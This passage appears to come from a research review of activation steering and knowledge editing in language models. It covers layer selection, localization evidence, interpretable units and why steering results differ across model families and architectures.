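Later studies support a weaker link between interpretation and control. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and editing identified early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The best layers for the two overlapped but were not identical, so Park and Jo still chose the layers by testing edits.

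Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that one well-chosen layer works for most facts in a given model. To find it, they compute two gradients with respect to each layer's weights, one for the loss on the old answer and one for the loss on the new answer, and pick the layer where the dot product of the two gradients is largest. In GPT-2 XL, this raised the overall editing score by an average of only 1.9 percent over tracing, though the gain was larger in some other cases. Tracing still did better than picking a layer at random.

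These results are compatible if tracing finds a useful region on average but is unreliable for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that, for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, rewording the prompt moved the layer with the largest effect from 16 to 12 or 20. A measure that changes this much with the wording can't predict much about one fact.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behavior is localized where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the heads whose outputs best reveal whether an answer is true. In Alpaca 7B, the 16 heads selected this way clearly beat random heads when the edit used the difference in means. But when the researchers trained the edit to make the model prefer true answers, 16 random heads often worked just as well, and about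 as well as fine-tuning every layer's attention output. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, though none of the five was good at detecting truth.

The usual edit made the selected heads look special partly because it used the same statistics that had selected them. Edits work in many places, so success in one place doesn't show that it is special. The subspace illusion is a different problem, in which the trained direction works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

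### The case for a unit that people can check

Interpretable units may still be preferable, because control isn't the only aim. Someone who has to approve an edit may accept a weaker one if they know what it changes. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a unit's label might help a reviewer anticipate effects that the tests miss. For example, if an edit meant to make replies more polite also amplifies a feature for agreeing with the user, a reviewer could object before any user makes a dangerous request.

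The best evidence that interpretable units are good for control comes from SHIFT, in which a person inspected features to find and remove a classifier's reliance on gender. But for a classifier, the reviewer mainly needs to know what a feature detects. Someone steering a model's text needs to know how changing the feature will affect that text, which the usual labels may not describe.

Inspection can also mislead. A reviewer who judged Nadaf's vectors by their top tokens would have rejected some of the best ones. Nadaf concludes that only behavioural tests are reliable for judging a steering vector. A clear label may instead lead a reviewer to approve an edit without testing it enough.

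To show that labels help, an experiment would have to measure how well people judge edits. The researchers could prepare 40 edits with the same target effect, half of which also cause harm, such as more answers to dangerous requests. The harm should appear only on rare inputs, so that ordinary samples don't reveal it. All reviewers would see the same sample replies and have the same time. One group would also see the correct feature labels, another would see labels taken from other features, and a third would see no labels.

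Each reviewer would decide which edits to reject and predict which other behaviours had changed. The labels would be useful if the group with correct labels caught more of the harmful edits than both other groups without rejecting more of the harmless ones. The group with wrong labels is needed because any plausible description might make people more careful or more confident. A fourth group should spend the time running extra behavioural tests instead of reading labels, since that is the realistic alternative.

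A second comparison would measure the benefit. Reviewers would use behavioural tests alone to judge the strongest edit available from any unit, and both tests and labels to judge a weaker edit made from labelled features. If they missed 8 of 20 harmful edits in the first case and 3 of 20 in the second, a developer could decide whether the difference was worth the lost control. If they missed the same number in both cases, the developer would have no reason to accept a weaker edit to make checking easier.

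## Why results differ between model families

Function vectors steered GPT-J and Llama 2 well but have little effect in many other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 simple tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. It compared each model's steered accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt to its unsteered accuracy with five.

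They also tested task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, recorded at the last token of a prompt with worked examples. It replaces the activation at that layer on a prompt without examples. The only choice is the layer, since there are no heads to rank and no strength to set.

The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that reached a given share of five-shot accuracy, always at the best layer.

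| Method | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, after a search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The default settings were a strength of 1 and at most 16 heads, or 64 in models above 14 billion parameters. Searching up to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64 raised the share of pairs at the 90 percent mark from 20 to 52 percent, so unsuitable settings explain many of the failures. The remaining failures are harder to blame on settings, because the search tends to overstate performance. In a 32-layer model it covers 2,048 combinations, and the researchers kept the best of these noisy results, each measured on just 50 test words.

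The number of attention heads the edit needs also varies greatly between models. When the task was naming capitals, a function vector in Mistral 7B had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. GPT-J nearly reached its best accuracy with 2 of its 448 heads. A small set of heads is therefore a good unit for this task in GPT-J, but selecting heads narrows the search very little in Mistral.

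### The explanations Da Silva and colleagues examined

One possible explanation is that many recent models go through a second stage of pretraining, on better text with a lower learning rate, which might make answers appear only late in the network. OLMo was the only model with public checkpoints from both stages, and its checkpoints at the end of each stage looked much the same. After 100 billion training tokens, long before the second stage, its answers already appeared late in the network. This is evidence against the explanation, but only for one model.

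The researchers then compared architectures, including the number of layers and heads, vocabulary and hidden layer sizes, attention type and activation function. No difference matched the pattern of failures. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, which learned to imitate a larger model's predictions, a method called distillation. When the researchers applied the readout to its early layers, the top token already had a probability of nearly 1, which they did not see in other models. They speculated that the amount and quality of training data matter, but did not test this.

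The lack of a pattern is weak evidence against any single cause, because the models differ in architecture, data and training at once, and the effect of one difference can easily mask the effect of another.

### The concept or the model

An earlier study suggests that how well steering works depends more on the concept than on the model. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. They applied each vector at seven strengths, fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers, and used its slope as the measure of steerability. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.59 when they added instructions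 to the prompts that were absent from the vectors' training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

The two studies are compatible because a rank correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the effect. If steering moves three behaviours by 4, 2 and 1 in one model and by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in another, the correlation is perfect, although the second model is much harder to steer. The studies also intervened on different units. Tan and colleagues used a direction in the residual stream, while a function vector also depends on finding the right attention heads. Two models are also too few to tell how much families differ.

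Billa's 2026 study extends the agreement to more models. The readout's detection scores for concepts in Gemma 2 2B predicted how well steering towards those concepts worked in Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted steering in the same Llama model almost as well (0.85), so Billa suggests screening concepts on a small model first. All of these results are for single-word answers.

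Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, come closest to a replication of Tan and colleagues. They tested 38 datasets in six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each dataset and layer, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{tr}(\Sigma^-)} ,$$

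where $v$ is the difference in means and the denominator is the total variance within the two classes. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 in every model. Braun's measure of agreement between examples, originally tested on Llama 2, did nearly as well.

The correlation between steerability and how cleanly the activations separate stayed at 0.74 after controlling for the dataset. The same questions can therefore be easier or harder to steer depending on this separation. But the data include many layers of each model, so much of the remaining variation may be between layers rather than model families. The evidence is also correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions.

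### Carrying a direction from one family to another

Another approach is to ask whether a direction found in one model works in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this for refusal in 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the activations of one to those of the other. They sent the first model's refusal direction through the map, added the result to the second model's stream and counted how often it refused harmless requests. Their measure compares this with the effect of the second model's own direction:

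$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0} ,$$

where $E_0$ is the refusal rate without steering.

Recovery averaged 54 percent with a map fitted to ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised the average to 102 percent, and recovery was then just as high between families as within them. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent. Model families therefore seem to store much the same concept of refusal in differently oriented streams.

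Data coverage may also explain failures within a family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved steering vectors for languages from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. The smaller model's own vectors gave an accuracy of 0.31 on Bulgarian-English and 0.42 on Czech-English, but the transferred vectors gave 0.01 and 0.02. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better.

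Armstrong and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each target model. They also left out models whose own direction didn't work, such as Mistral 7B, whose direction made it refuse only 20 percent of harmless requests. The high recovery therefore doesn't show that the same settings work for every model.

### Activation scale and depth

The strengths Armstrong and colleagues needed show how much a fixed setting can distort a comparison. They expressed strength as a fraction of the typical length of the model's activations, which removes differences in overall scale. For each model, the table gives the lowest of five strengths at which the model's own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless requests.

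| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.4 (1B) | 0.8 (8B) | 0.8 (70B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.2 (1.5B) | 0.4 (7B) | 0.8 (72B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.4 (2B) | 0.4 (9B) | 0.1 (27B) |

The required steering strength varies about as much within families as between them. A study that tuned the strength on Gemma 2 9B and applied the resulting value of 0.4 to every model would conclude that refusal is hard to steer in Llama 3.1 8B, and it would use four times the necessary strength on Gemma 2 27B. Correcting for the length of the activations is not enough to remove these differences.

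The best depth also varies. All these models were steered halfway through their layers except Qwen2.5 72B, whose direction worked only three quarters of the way through. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) added function vectors a third of the way through each model, as Todd and colleagues had done. That depth worked for most of their models, but the base version of Llama 3.1 8B seemed hard to steer until they searched for a better layer.

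### Extra normalisation layers

In most models, a layer normalises the activation before its attention block and adds the block's output to the stream as it is. Gemma 2 normalises the output as well, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) sets out. If $z_h$ is what head $h$ would otherwise write to the stream, the block adds

$$a = g \odot \frac{\sum_h z_h}{\text{rms}\left(\sum_h z_h\right)} ,$$

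where rms is the root mean square of the coordinates and $g$ a list of learned gains that multiply them one by one. The heads then share a scale, and changing one head changes what all the others contribute.

Suppose two heads write $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and all gains are 1. Without the extra normalisation, removing the second head leaves the first head's contribution at $(3, 0)$. With the normalisation, the block adds $(0.85, 1.13)$ when both heads are active and $(1.41, 0)$ when the second is removed, so the first head's contribution grows by two thirds even though it wasn't edited. The normalisation also limits how strong an edit can be. If we multiply the remaining head's output by ten, the block still adds $(1.41, 0)$.

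A vector added to the stream after this step avoids both problems. The extra normalisation is therefore a reason to expect families to differ in which unit works best, as well as in how easy they are to steer. Such differences do occur. Generative Causal Mediation's lead over probes depended on the model, and AUSteer did best on MLP outputs in Llama and Gemma but on attention heads in Qwen. Nobody has traced either difference to normalisation.

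The standard recipe for function vectors also needs a correction in these models, because it adds up the heads' outputs without accounting for the normalisation that rescales them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the error in OLMo, which has used the same kind of normalisation since its second version. Adding up the heads' contributions gave 3.05 without the normalisation and 0.9999 with it, where an exact reconstruction gives 1. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) makes a similar correction for Gemma 3 by computing the shared scale from the full sum and applying it to each head. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggests that function vectors may need scaling up in the later layers of Gemma 3, partly because of its normalisation and partly because its residual stream grows with depth.

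The extra normalisation can't fully explain weak function vectors. Da Silva and colleagues found that these vectors worked about as well in OLMo 2, which has the extra normalisation, as in the first OLMo, which doesn't. In Gemma 2, the results varied and were especially poor in the 27-billion-parameter model.

### Shared key-value heads

Attention heads use keys to select which earlier tokens to read and values to determine what to copy from them. In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. These heads still attend to different tokens and write to the residual stream through different weights, so researchers can edit each head's output separately. But an edit to the shared keys or values affects every head in the group.

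Attention heads share keys and values in Mistral 7B but not in GPT-J, which fits the difference in how many heads an intervention needs in each model. However, heads in Llama 2 70B also share them, and Todd and colleagues needed only a small fraction of its heads.

### Distillation and post-training

Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, is the single cause with the best evidence. Davidson and colleagues built function vectors from prompts that state a task in words instead of giving examples. OLMo 2 7B has four released checkpoints: the base model, then one each after fine-tuning on example replies, training on preferred replies, and reinforcement learning. These share an architecture and pretraining, so only the later training differs. The vectors became more effective after fine-tuning and again after training on preferred replies, but their effectiveness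 hardly changed after reinforcement learning. Vectors built from worked examples were effective in all four checkpoints.

Da Silva and colleagues found that post-training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse. The effect also varies by model family. Nadaf found that steering accuracy was 21 percentage points higher in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the base version, compared with 9 points in Gemma 2 9B and 7 in Mistral 7B. A study that compares a base model from one family with a chat model from another therefore can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of model family.

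Distillation is a less well-supported explanation. Vectors built from instructions worked well even in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a distilled model, while the other base models did worse. Davidson and colleagues also added vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. This helped considerably in three cases but not in the distilled Llama 3.2 models. However, those models were also the smallest in the study, so size could be the reason.

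### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some models replace each layer's MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A small network called the router picks them. The output is

$$m = \sum_{e \in \text{top } k} p_e(h)\, E_e(h) ,$$

where $E_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $p_e(h)$ the weight that the router gives it. This adds a possible unit of intervention. One could switch an expert off, force the router to choose it, or change its weight.

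An expert in a mixture-of-experts model is larger than a neuron and smaller than a layer's whole MLP. A model with 48 layers of 128 experts has 6,144 of them, which is few enough to test individually and not many more than the number of attention heads in Llama 2 70B. But unlike a neuron, which always writes in the same direction, an expert produces output whose direction depends on the token, so switching one off may remove a grammatical ending in one sentence and a fact in another.

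Experts can also make other edits less predictable. Suppose the router picks one expert per token and scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.9. A steering vector that raises B's score by 0.05 leaves the choice unchanged, but one that raises it by 0.15 sends the token to B. Doubling the steering strength can therefore much more than double the effect. Steering in the residual stream still works in at least one model with experts, the 35-billion-parameter model in which researchers steered an AI agent's traits.

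Experts may also change how much the attention heads contribute to the output. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compared small transformers trained with different feed-forward blocks. On one addition task, attention supplied about 60 percent of the correct answer's logit in the mixture-of-experts version. On another task, modular addition, the feed-forward blocks supplied 88 to 99 percent, so the split also depends on the task. Most of these models had no normalisation layers, and adding them preserved the overall patterns but made the differences smaller. These results are weak evidence about large language models, and none of the comparisons of units described earlier includes an expert.

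### Differences that come from the research

Some apparent differences between families may come from how researchers test them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sorted questions by whether a model answered them correctly and computed a difference in means between the two groups. The group without correct answers contained both wrong answers and refusals, and refusals made up 82 percent of it in Llama, 92 percent in Qwen and 68 percent in Gemma. The resulting vector therefore represents a somewhat different mixture in each model, even though the questions and the formula are the same.

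Small changes to a method can matter as much as the choice of model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared two ways to apply the same function vectors, in tests that included Gemma 2 2B. Adding each head's average at that head gave a mean accuracy of 0.570, while adding the sum of these averages at one layer gave 0.442.

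A successful edit can also mean different things in different models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors with other directions of the same length. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of four other directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, but three comparison directions had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67. Without this comparison, function vectors would appear to work in both models, although much of the effect in Qwen isn't specific to the task.

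Scoring can also mislead. DoLa, the third method that Da Silva and colleagues tested, compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one to make answers more factual. The original study covered only the first Llama family and summed scores that were not proper log-probabilities, which favoured longer answers. DoLa seemed to raise Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.64 on one measure of truthfulness, but with correct scoring it reached 0.52. Most other models gained little or nothing. Da Silva and colleagues then shifted Llama 2 7B's scores to make them all positive and added 20 to each, which raised the same measure from 0.43 to 0.62 without using DoLa.

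Sampling error is also large. With 50 test items and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so two models can easily appear to differ by 10 points when their true accuracy is the same. In studies of open-ended text, different judges and instructions add more noise, as the changing AxBench scores for the same SAE features showed.

The main problem with comparing SAE features across model families is that most of the steering results described here used the SAEs published for Gemma 2. AxBench's low score for SAE features might therefore partly reflect Gemma's normalisation or distillation, or the quality of those SAEs. Repeating the test in Mistral may first require training SAEs. If these do worse, the cause could be the model or a less successful training run.

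### An experiment to separate the causes

One way to isolate an architectural cause is to train models that differ only in that feature. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), a study of how layers change the stream, removed the extra normalisation from trained Gemma 3 models and also trained small variants of Gemma 3 from scratch. Training from scratch is more informative for steering, because a trained model's weights have adapted to its normalisation, and removing it may disrupt the whole model.

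The experiment could vary four things: extra normalisation, shared key-value heads, distillation, and experts instead of ordinary MLPs. Testing every combination takes 16 designs, but a balanced set of eight, with each option present in four and absent in four, is enough to estimate each main effect. Three random seeds per design would make 24 models, all with the same training text, tokenizer and number of active parameters. Training a model with a billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or roughly 400 hours on one H100 GPU, so all 24 would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, plus the compute for a distillation teacher. Each model would then go through the same post-training, with a checkpoint saved after each stage.

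The researchers would next steer all models on the same tasks, using residual stream directions, attention heads, MLP neurons, SAE features and, where they exist, experts. They would train every SAE with the same recipe. For each unit, they would choose the layer and strength on separate examples and test the edit on 500 new ones, which reduces the standard error to about 2 percentage points. They would also repeat the test with settings copied from a single reference model.

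| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same concepts are hard to steer in every model | The concept or dataset matters most |
| Gaps shrink when each model gets its own settings | Earlier studies tuned on too few models |
| Extra normalisation weakens edits to heads and neurons but not to the stream | The best unit depends on the architecture |
| Models that differ only in their seed vary as much as different designs | Chance in training explains much of the variation |
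| Gaps appear only after post-training | Developers' training recipes matter more than architecture |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the design would show how much each contributes. It would not cover differences in training data. Testing those would require a second set of models that share one architecture but are trained on different kinds of text.

Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. Billa found that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion. The most important comparison, such as the one with and without extra normalisation, is therefore worth repeating at 7 billion parameters or more.
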